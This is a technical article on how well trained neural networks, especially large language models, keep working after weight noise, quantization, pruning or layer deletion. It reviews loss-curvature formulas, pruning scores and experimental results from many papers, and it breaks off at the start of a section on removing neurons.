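# Robustness of Trained Neural Networks to Small Structural Changes

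## What counts as a small structural change, and what counts as still working

A trained neural network is robust to structural change to the extent that it keeps doing its task after someone alters its weights, neurons or layers. People alter trained networks to make them smaller, to run them on imprecise hardware, or to find out what some part of them does. The effects vary widely. A language model usually makes much the same predictions after one of its middle layers is removed, but another model of similar design does no better than chance when one particular weight out of seven billion is set to zero.

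### Weights, layers and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum to produce one number. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side on the same input. Deep networks stack layers, so that later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

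Much of the recent evidence concerns large language models. Such a model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To score the model, take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and flip the sign. If "all" came next, the score is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. Had the model given "all" a probability of only 0.01, the score would be 4.6. The average over a text of T tokens is the loss:

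$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so adding 1 to the loss multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7. Lower is better for both numbers. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking evenly among ten tokens. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), a study of critical neurons, uses perplexity as its main measure partly because it is so sensitive to local damage. The exponential also makes heavy damage look much larger in perplexity than in loss. A rise in perplexity from 10 to 40,000 corresponds to a rise in loss from 2.3 to 10.6.

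Training sets the weights by gradient descent. For every weight, a program computes whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in those directions and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data. The change to each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so even a small step is a coordinated change to the whole network.

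Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their layers connect in an unusual way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design as a series of blocks around a shared running sum, the residual stream. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention layer then moves information between token positions, and a second layer made of ordinary neurons (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their results back into it. Writing x for the stream and f for what block number ℓ computes:

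$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

At the end of the model, the stream is the embedding plus everything the blocks added, and a last step turns it into scores for the next token. The bare x on the right-hand side is the residual connection, which carries information past a block unchanged. When experimenters delete "a layer" of a transformer, they usually mean a whole block, attention and MLP together. If block ℓ is deleted, the next block still receives x, the sum without block ℓ's term. In a plain stack without residual connections, it would receive nothing.

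### The kinds of change

From here on, "mutation" means a small change to a network's weights, neurons, layers or wiring without a matching adjustment elsewhere. The word comes from genetics. Geneticists are interested in uncoordinated changes partly because of an argument that anything that evolves must tolerate them.

The mildest kind is noise on the weights. The experimenter draws a random number for each weight, usually from a bell curve of width σ, and adds it. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), which concerns chips that store weights as imprecise analog quantities, adds noise to the weights and biases of the linear layers but not to the embeddings or the final output layer. It draws the noise once and keeps it fixed while the model writes its whole answer. This makes the noise a lasting change to the network, whereas noise redrawn at each token might average out. The paper measures damage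 as the performance lost at each of seven values of σ, with three random draws at each. Plotting performance against the amount of change gives a damage curve.

Other changes remove part of the network and leave the rest as it was. Setting a weight to zero removes one connection, and fixing a neuron's output at zero or at its average value removes the neuron. Researchers call such a removal ablation when they want to learn what the part does, and pruning when they want a smaller network.

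Whole layers, or blocks, can also be deleted, swapped or repeated. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) delete a block by letting the residual connection skip it, and swap two neighbours by running block ℓ+1 before block ℓ. Repetition means running one block, or several consecutive blocks, a second time before moving on. Swapping and repeating change only the sequence of blocks, not their weights.

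Finally, a designer can change the architecture, such as the number of layers or the wiring between them, and then train the result. This tests whether the design tolerates change, rather than whether a particular set of trained weights does. Strictly, it isn't a mutation of a trained network, because the training that follows adjusts the weights to fit the change.

"Small" changes vary widely in size. One block of a 32-block model holds about 3% of the weights in its blocks, while changing one weight in a seven-billion-weight model is about as small a change as anyone can make. Larger changes in this range don't always do more harm.

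### Three questions about an altered network

People who call a network robust may be answering any of three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Lad and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 and Pythia models, two families of openly available language models, still work immediately after a structural change, with no further training. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy when a layer was deleted or two adjacent layers were swapped. Interfering with the first layer, however, was catastrophic.

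Recovery after retraining is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Training can build a working network from random weights, so with enough data and time nearly any damaged network will recover. The useful measure is how much retraining the network needs compared with training one from scratch.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measure the share of random perturbations that raise a model's score by at least a chosen margin. This is different from measuring robustness, because a network that no change affected would be perfectly robust but have no better variants, while a network that lost performance under most changes could still have a few.

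### Random changes and chosen ones

All three questions are incomplete until we specify how the changes are chosen. A network that withstands random changes can fail completely under changes of the same size chosen to do harm.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and worst-case changes to a model's weights. They treated the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, moved that point in random directions, and scored the model on benchmarks along the way. Different random directions gave nearly identical results. For Qwen2.5-7B on one safety benchmark, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. They then used optimization to search for the most damaging direction and rescaled it to the same length as the random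 ones. Along that direction, the models lost every capability tested at the smallest step plotted. Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these extremes.

This is consistent because, in a space of that many dimensions, a damaging direction can exist and still be so rare that random sampling will almost never find it. So robustness to random noise doesn't imply robustness to an adversary with access to the weights, and finding a tiny edit that wrecks a model doesn't show that the model is fragile to accidental changes.

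Choosing which weights to change also takes more skill than picking the ones that look important. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed between one and six weights in each of five models, at positions that earlier work had identified as producing spikes in the network's internal signals. All five models collapsed. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the corresponding layers and found no measurable effect.

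### What counts as still working

Whether a changed network still works depends on the test as well as the change. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, a total failure by that measure. But its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing gives about 25%. The multiple-choice test takes whichever of four fixed answers has the highest probability under the model, so a model can still rank the answers well after it has lost the ability to produce coherent text.

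Chen and colleagues found their flat regions when they graded each answer as right or wrong. When they graded the same models by probabilities, performance declined smoothly. Right-or-wrong grading detects a change only if it is large enough to flip an answer, so some of the apparent robustness comes from the grading method, but probably not all of it. Chen and colleagues also observed that inside the flat region a model's sentences often changed while its final answer stayed correct, which suggests more than tiny shifts in confidence.

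Software shows more clearly how much the test matters. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to a small sorting program. About a quarter of the edits passed tests that checked the output, while 84.8% passed a test that required only that the program compile and run without crashing.

### Two measures of robustness

Mutational robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its function under mutations. The two common ways to measure it both start from a fixed distribution of changes, such as adding noise of width 0.01 to every weight or removing one neuron chosen uniformly at random.

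One measure is the expected rise in loss. With θ for the original weights and Δ for a random change (removing a weight counts as adding its negative):

$$\text{expected damage} = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta)\big]$$

A robust network has a value near zero. The other measure is the share of neutral changes, meaning changes with no measurable effect, where "measurable" requires a tolerance ε:

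$$\text{neutral share} = \Pr_{\Delta}\big[\,|L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta)| < \varepsilon\,\big]$$

A robust network has a value near one. The same two formulas apply to layers, and to any test other than loss, with the altered network's score replacing L(θ+Δ).

Biologists and computer scientists have long used both measures under the same name. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines a genotype's robustness as the fraction of its single-mutation neighbours whose fitness is within a set tolerance of its own. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen also count neutral neighbours in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, and Schulte and colleagues count program variants that pass every test. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) instead uses an average, dividing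 the mean score of 100 mutants by the score of the original. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* averages over all single mutations except the beneficial ones, which is sensible because a few large gains can hide many losses in a plain average.

### The averaging device and the chain

Two imaginary machines show how the measures behave. The averaging device adds up the outputs of 100 identical units and divides by 100. If one unit fails and outputs zero, the device's output falls by 1%, and if ten fail, it falls by 10%. The chain also has 100 parts, but each passes its result to the next, so if any part fails, the chain produces no output.

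Now take a third machine, in which 99 parts are spares that do nothing and one part does all the work. Removing one part at random from each machine gives these figures:

| Machine | Average loss of output | Neutral share, tolerance 0.5% | Neutral share, tolerance 2% | Worst single removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging device | 1% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Chain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
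| 99 spares, one essential part | 1% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The averaging device and the machine with spares are equally robust by average loss. The machine with spares scores much higher by neutral share with a tight tolerance, and the averaging device scores as badly as the chain. If the tolerance is loosened to 2%, the averaging device scores highest. The two also differ in risk, because after ten random failures the averaging device is certain to be running at 90%, while the machine with spares has a 90% chance of running perfectly and a 10% chance of not running at all.

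Real networks contain both patterns. The residual stream is a sum of many contributions, like the averaging device, but each block also computes on what earlier blocks wrote, like the chain. Other networks also show a mix of harmless and fatal changes. In the model gene networks of *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype*, most connections are neutral, but a few are essential, and deleting one of those leaves fitness near zero. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar two-peaked distribution of mutation effects in artificial networks, where many mutations are lethal and many others are neutral or nearly so.

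The disagreement between measures is extreme in language models. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed one weight in Mistral-7B, perplexity became infinite and ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would score. If every other single-weight removal in that model were harmless, the fraction of neutral removals would round to 1 at nine decimal places, and the average drop in accuracy would be less than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point. The average perplexity would still be infinite because of that one weight. An experimenter who removed a thousand weights at random, one at a time, would have about one chance in seven million of including it, and would otherwise report that the network had no weak points.

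## Small random changes to all the weights

Adding random noise changes every weight slightly, rather than making a large change to one weight as zeroing does. When the noise is small enough, its average effect on the loss depends only on the width of the noise and the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.

### The expected rise in loss

Let Δᵢ be the noise on weight i, with width σ as before and independent of the noise on every other weight. For small changes, a Taylor expansion splits the new loss into the old loss, a slope term and a curvature term:

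$$L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \sum_i g_i\Delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes as weight j changes. The matrix of these rates is the Hessian.

Now average over many draws of the noise. Each Δᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the slope term averages to zero, even if training stopped before the slopes themselves reached zero. Products of two different weights' changes also average to zero, because the changes are independent. Only the squares survive, and each of them averages σ²:

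$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\Delta)] - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_i H_{ii} = \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

The sum of the diagonal entries is the trace, written Tr(H).

Suppose a hypothetical network has a billion weights and an average curvature of 0.0001, giving a trace of 100,000. Noise of width 0.002 raises the loss by ½ × 0.000004 × 100,000 = 0.2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which multiplies the perplexity by 1.22. Doubling the noise quadruples the rise to 0.8 nats and multiplies the perplexity by 2.2. Noise a tenth of the original width raises the loss by 0.002 nats, which few tests would detect.

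A single draw is also usually close to the average, because the curvature term adds up so many small contributions. If every curvature in the made-up network equals 0.0001 and we ignore the slopes, a draw typically differs from the 0.2-nat average by only about 0.00001 nats. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that changes in different random directions did nearly identical damage.

*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) notes that real Hessians have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the Hessian's principal directions, so changing the weights can be ruinous along a few directions and barely matter along most. Suppose the made-up network has one direction with a curvature of 1, ten thousand times the average. Random noise is spread over all billion directions, so the part along this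 one raises the loss by only 0.000002 nats. The whole noise vector has a length of about 63, but a step of just 0.63 straight along the sharp direction would raise the loss by 0.2 nats.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula keeps only the first two terms of the expansion, so it should fail once the noise is large. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) checked this on three small language models by moving the weights further and further in a random direction. The real loss matched the formula at first and then rose well above it. The same happened when they moved the weights towards a fine-tuned version of the model.

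In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error when they fine-tuned models with 60 million parameters (nearly all weights) on computer code. The formula usually overestimated the rise in loss on the original text. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning data, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The formula seems safe for comparing how networks respond to small changes, but not for forecasting the loss after a large one.

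The formula predicts task scores even less well. When Chen and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a set of programming problems fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.86 at a width of 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004 and zero at 0.006. The formula predicts that the rise in loss at 0.006 is only 2.25 times the rise at 0.004, but when answers are graded as right or wrong, that can be enough to make them all fail.

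### Flat minima, and an objection

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly in most directions around it, and sharp if it rises quickly. According to the formula, flat minima withstand small noise better. Many researchers have hoped that flatness also explains why networks do well on data they haven't seen.

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change its measured flatness without changing the function it computes. The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, whose product should be 1. If the loss is ½(ab − 1)², then a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give zero loss and compute the same function. But the trace of the Hessian is a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The same is true of any neuron whose output scales with its input, because multiplying its incoming weights by ten and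 dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling can therefore make a flat minimum sharp without changing any predictions, so flatness by itself can't explain how good those predictions are.

This objection has much less force when the subject is robustness. If noise of width 0.1 hits both weights, the expected loss is 0.01 when both are 1 and 0.5 when a is 10. The rescaled network really is fifty times more fragile to that noise, and the trace correctly reflects it. What the example does establish is that robustness depends on the kind of noise as well as on the weights. If the noise is proportional to each weight, the formula becomes

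$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_i \theta_i^2 H_{ii}$$

and rescaling has no effect, because a weight that is ten times larger also receives ten times the noise. Experimenters choose between these conventions, and it makes their noise levels hard to compare. Springer and colleagues use something in between: they scale the noise in each layer to the spread of that layer's weights before training.

Watts and colleagues accept that sharpness needs careful interpretation, but point out that empirically it is still a useful predictor of performance on new data. Their claim is about networks produced by ordinary training, so a deliberately rescaled network doesn't refute it.

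In their own experiments, they tested whether training for flatness makes models more robust, using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At every step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This steers training away from places where nearby weights have a high loss. Across models of 20 to 150 million parameters, Gaussian noise degraded the SAM versions less than versions trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, even though the SAM versions' loss before the noise was similar or slightly worse.

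### Rounding as noise

Quantization rounds each weight to a point on a grid so that it can be stored in fewer bits, usually to save memory. If the grid points are s apart, rounding to the nearest one moves no weight by more than s/2. If the errors spread evenly over that range, their variance is s²/12, and substituting this for σ² gives an expected rise in loss of s²Tr(H)/24. This estimate treats rounding error as random noise, although the same weight always rounds the same way.

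Suppose the weights of the made-up network lie between −0.05 and 0.05, with evenly spaced grid points across that range:

| Bits per weight | Grid points | Typical error | Expected rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 nats |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0019 | 0.19 nats |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0041 | 0.85 nats |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the spacing between the values a weight can take, and so quadruples the damage. This is why rounding to 8 bits does very little damage and problems start at around 3 or 4 bits.

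*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) describes two common ways that practical methods improve on plain rounding. One gives each small group of weights, typically 128, its own scale, so that an unusually large weight widens the spacing between rounded values only within its group. The other chooses the rounded values to preserve each layer's output instead of keeping every weight as close as possible to its original value.

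The measured increase in loss from 4-bit rounding is about as large as the table suggests, though the table's inputs are invented. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 3.4–4.5% in the small model nanoGPT and by 10.2–14.6% in Pythia-70M, also small, depending on the optimizer. These rises equal an increase in loss of between 0.03 and 0.14 nats. Sharpness-aware training helped only a little. With the Muon optimizer, for instance, it reduced the rise in Pythia-70M's perplexity from 10.96% to 10.20%.

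Watts and colleagues report larger gains. SAM cut the rise in loss from 0.14 to 0.08 nats for a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, and by a factor of two to three for the longest-trained models. They also took OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual method. Before rounding, the SAM version scored slightly lower on benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but it lost 40% less of its score to 4-bit rounding.

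Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues show that the curvature of the loss can matter more than how far the weights move. They trained copies of a 160-million-parameter model at different learning rates, which set the size of each gradient-descent step. Rounding the weights to 4 bits moved the models trained at higher learning rates further from their original weights but raised their loss less, because the loss was flatter around those weights.

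### Longer training and greater sensitivity

If curvature determines the damage, training that raises curvature makes a network more fragile. Springer and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining, the initial training on general text, has this effect. They trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run so that no model was left unfinished. Then they added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity on the same kind of text.

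The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise raised its perplexity. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Without noise, the models kept improving with more training. With noise, perplexity follows a U-shaped curve as the training budget grows, falling while the improvement outweighs the growing sensitivity and then rising. With more noise, the rise begins at a smaller budget.

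They also prove this for a simplified case, a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions. This network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss, but the larger weights that carry the feature also amplify any noise, which adds 2dγ²s, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the width of the noise. Learning the feature therefore lowers the noisy network's loss only if s is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.1, a feature of strength 1 removes 1 from the loss and adds 0.1, while a feature of strength 0.05 removes 0.0025 and adds 0.005. Since the network learns weaker features later, after some point each new feature raises the noisy network's loss.

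The evidence from larger models concerns fine-tuning instead of random noise. Springer and colleagues took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at many points in its training, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, by up to 3% on a test of instruction-following and by about 2% on several standard benchmarks. After fine-tuning, it performed at about the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining, although the losses were small.

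They found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at budgets up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, or this one may not have been trained for long enough. Three trillion tokens is 3,000 per parameter for OLMo-1B but only about 430 for the 7B model. If the effect depends on this ratio, a 7B model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the point where the effect began in OLMo-1B.

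### Tokens or learning rate?

Later work confirms that sensitivity can rise during pretraining but disputes that the number of tokens is the cause. The saved copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run in which the learning rate fell throughout, so later copies had both more training text and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues recognised this problem, so they trained each of their small models through its own complete learning-rate schedule.

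Some training runs separate the effect of training length from that of lowering the learning rate, because they hold the rate constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained this way. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the damage from rounding its weights to 4 bits stayed roughly level over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant rate, then rose sharply once the rate began to fall. They then trained their own 160-million-parameter model, lowering the rate at different points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens, and the final damage was about the same each time. The trace of the Hessian also stayed level while the rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, as the formula predicts.

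With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, the damage grew with the number of training tokens. Springer and colleagues used cosine schedules for their small models, so the schedule may explain part of the effect they attributed to longer training. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the damage still grew slowly in a 70-million-parameter model trained with a schedule that holds the rate constant and then lowers it.

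Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, repeated the test with Gaussian noise. They measured how much the noise changed the next-token predictions of five open models at successive stages of pretraining. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, were trained at a constant learning rate that was later lowered. In both, sensitivity to the noise stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose sharply. From the same point in pretraining, SmolLM3 also began to forget much more when fine-tuned.

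Their attempt to show cause and effect failed, however. They resumed SmolLM3's training from a late stage and ran it for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sensitivity changed in the same way in both runs, declining slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, or that a change of training text disrupted it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues provide better evidence because they controlled training from the start, although their runs concern rounding and a much smaller model.

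Watts and colleagues found that AdamW models became more sensitive to noise, rounding and fine-tuning as training grew to 192 billion tokens. They also found that SAM, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final learning rate decay each reduced this sensitivity, though sometimes they made the unaltered model slightly worse. Loss was lowest when the decay took up 20% of training, but the model was most robust to fine-tuning when it took up 5%, the shortest decay they tried.

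The optimizer matters too. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning. They link this reversal to the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong answers' scores, relative to the spread of the wrong answers' scores.

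The 2–3% loss in a model trained on 3 trillion tokens also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again used the saved copies of OLMo-1B and compared three methods: switching abruptly to the new data, switching gradually, and mixing in some of the original pretraining text throughout. The last two reduced the harm from overtraining.

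In contrast, Chen and colleagues tracked a model through pretraining and found that the region of harmless noise around its weights grew wider. The results may conflict because Chen and colleagues generally measured performance with right-or-wrong scores, while Springer and colleagues used perplexity. When a model has become more certain of its answers, its loss can rise further before any answer changes.

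### Diffusion and autoregressive models

The damage from noise also depends on how a model turns its predictions into text. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time, without revising earlier tokens. If noise causes one wrong token, the model predicts every later token from text that contains the mistake. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, fills in the positions where it is most confident, and leaves the rest for later rounds.

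*Beyond Autoregression* compares the two designs under noise proportional to each weight. In the tests below, a typical weight changed by about 15%, and the multiplications in the linear layers ran on real analog chips. The models in each of the two smaller pairs matched in size and training. The largest pair, the public models Llama-3-8B and LLaDA-8B, was tested on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

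| Size | Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 million | Rise in loss | 1.14% | 0.84% |
| 125 million | Rise in loss | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| 8 billion | Accuracy on GSM8K | 74.8% to 51.2% | 70.2% to 62.8% |

By the paper's threshold for acceptable damage, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise. The largest gap, between LLaDA and Llama-3, is the hardest to interpret because Llama-3 had trained on 6.5 times as many tokens. The paper treats the extra training as an advantage that LLaDA overcame, but if long pretraining makes models fragile, it could be part of the reason Llama-3 did worse.

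The paper tests two explanations for the difference. The first is that diffusion models average out errors over many rounds. If so, drawing fresh noise each round should help, but it didn't. The second is that leaving doubtful tokens open stops errors from spreading. The results support this, since forcing the model to settle a token in the first round instead of eight rounds later raised the later mismatch from 0.265 to 0.835 in the 45-million-parameter model, with a similar jump in the larger one. The second explanation accounts for the smaller pairs less well, because loss is normally computed on existing text, where no generated mistake can carry forward.

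The advantage also requires more computing time. With 512 rounds, LLaDA lost only 3.9% of its accuracy to the noise, but each answer took 5.6 seconds. With 64 rounds, each answer took 0.7 seconds, but LLaDA lost 40.4%, more than Llama-3's 31.6%.

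## Removing individual weights and neurons

Setting a weight to zero changes it by its whole value, so the damage depends heavily on which weight the experimenter picks. An experimenter who chooses well can remove half of a large language model's weights and preserve most of its ability, but removing a single critical weight can leave the model unable to write coherent text.

### Estimating a weight's importance

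The expansion used for random noise also covers removal. If weight k becomes zero and nothing else changes, then Δₖ = −θₖ, and the loss changes by about

$$-g_k\theta_k+\tfrac12H_{kk}\theta_k^2$$

In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla dropped the first term because a fully trained network should be at a minimum, where the slopes are zero. Their method, Optimal Brain Damage, uses the second term, half the curvature times the squared weight, as the importance score. A weight of 0.05 with a curvature of 0.0001 scores about 0.0000001 nats.

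The score assumes that removals don't interact, which is often false. If two equal weights carry the same signal to a neuron, removing both shifts the neuron's output twice as far as removing one. The loss grows with the square of the shift, so it increases four times as much, but adding the two scores predicts only twice as much. If the weights are equal and opposite, their contributions cancel, so removing both leaves the loss unchanged even though each has a high score.

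Computing the curvature for billions of weights also takes a lot of processing. Magnitude pruning avoids this by removing the smallest weights, which amounts to assuming that every weight has the same curvature. That assumption fails in large language models because some of their internal signals are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight that multiplies one of these signals can matter more than a larger weight elsewhere.

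Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each weight's size by the size of its input. Their score, called Wanda, is

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, and the second factor is the square root of the summed squares of input j over a sample of text. Take a neuron with a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 1 and a weight of 0.02 on an input of size 100. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight, which contributes 2 to the output. Wanda removes the first, which contributes 0.1.

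Removing the weight Wᵢⱼ changes output i by Wᵢⱼ times input j at each token, so the squared changes summed over tokens equal S², the square of the weight's Wanda score. Wanda is therefore a local version of Optimal Brain Damage that uses the change in one neuron's output instead of the change in the loss. It removes the same share of weights from every neuron, which assumes that all neurons' outputs are about equally worth preserving.

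### How much can be removed

A simple calculation shows why choosing which weights to remove helps so much. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the loss has the same curvature with respect to each weight, and the weights' effects on the loss don't interact. The damage is then proportional to the sum of the squares of the removed weights, and small weights add very little to that sum.

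| Weights removed | Share of the sum lost, random choice | Share lost, smallest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 70% | 70% | 22% |
| 90% | 90% | 56% |

Real networks show the same pattern, with a steeper decline. Sun, Liu and colleagues removed half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA models without retraining them. These layers hold about 99% of all the weights. Accuracy here is averaged over seven tasks.

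| Model | Measure | Intact | Smallest half removed | Half removed by Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-65B | Perplexity | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-7B | Accuracy | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | Accuracy | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

Most of Wanda's advantage comes from including input sizes in its score. When both methods rank weights across a whole layer and differ only in the score, LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 17.29 with magnitude pruning and 7.95 with Wanda.

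The rise in perplexity under Wanda corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.25 nats in both models. The larger model seems more robust when measured by accuracy, almost all of which it keeps, perhaps because its answers had more margin to begin with.

Removing 70% of the weights with Wanda raises LLaMA-7B's perplexity to 84.50. The loss rises by 2.7 nats, 11 times as much as at 50% removal, whereas the bell-curve calculation predicts only three times as much. Part of the difference is probably due to interactions that the scores ignore and to the failure of the quadratic approximation for such large changes.

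Some methods also adjust the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones. *SparseGPT* (2023) does this and removes 50–60% of the weights of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, with minor loss of accuracy. Magnitude pruning preserves the same model's accuracy only up to 10% removal and destroys it beyond 30%. The adjustment makes SparseGPT's result weaker evidence of mutational robustness, because the changes to the weights are coordinated. In LLaMA-7B, the adjustment makes almost no difference when 50% of the weights are removed: perplexity is 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda, which makes no adjustment. It matters more at 70%, where adjusting the surviving weights after Wanda selects which ones to remove lowers the perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65.

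*The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines essential sparsity as the share of weights that magnitude pruning can remove before performance starts to fall sharply, with a tolerance of 1%. The figure researchers quote most often is the paper's estimate of about 30–50%, across several language and vision models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

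This range overstates how much weight removal a network can withstand without further training. Jaiswal and colleagues chose the weights to remove without training, but in most experiments they then fine-tuned the surviving weights on the test task. Vicuna-7B was the only model they did not fine-tune after pruning. The fine-tuning probably explains much of the conflict with the result for OPT-175B, which collapsed within the same range.

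The turning point also depends on the task and the model, and more parameters don't reliably raise it. On a small test of logical inference, BERT-base, an older language model, reached it at around 60%, and OPT-1.3B at 40%, even though OPT-1.3B has roughly ten times as many parameters. BERT models also tolerated pruning better when they had trained on more varied text. Every BERT model in the comparison trained for the same number of steps, so this result is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer training increases sensitivity.

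Removing weights can reduce accuracy on some inputs much more than it reduces average accuracy. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, trained 30 copies each of pruned and unpruned models and looked for examples on which the two groups' majority predictions differed. In most of their experiments, removing up to half the weights caused a tolerable drop in average accuracy, though these models, too, were trained after or between the removals. Accuracy fell much further on the examples where the predictions differed.

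Part of that contrast follows from the definition, because the majority prediction can change only on the affected texts. These texts also tended to be longer and harder to read. In BERT, they included 80–100% of the training examples that most influenced learning, which Tropeano and colleagues identified by how far the model's early predictions were from the right labels.

The same experiments compare removing weights at random with removing chosen weights. Both methods in this table removed weights from BERT in stages and fine-tuned the rest. In the test, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

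| Weights removed | Predictions changed, random choice | Predictions changed, chosen by weight × gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 3% |
| 50% | 11% | 5% |
| 70% | 17% | 8% |
| 90% | 66% | 13% |

### Removing neurons at random

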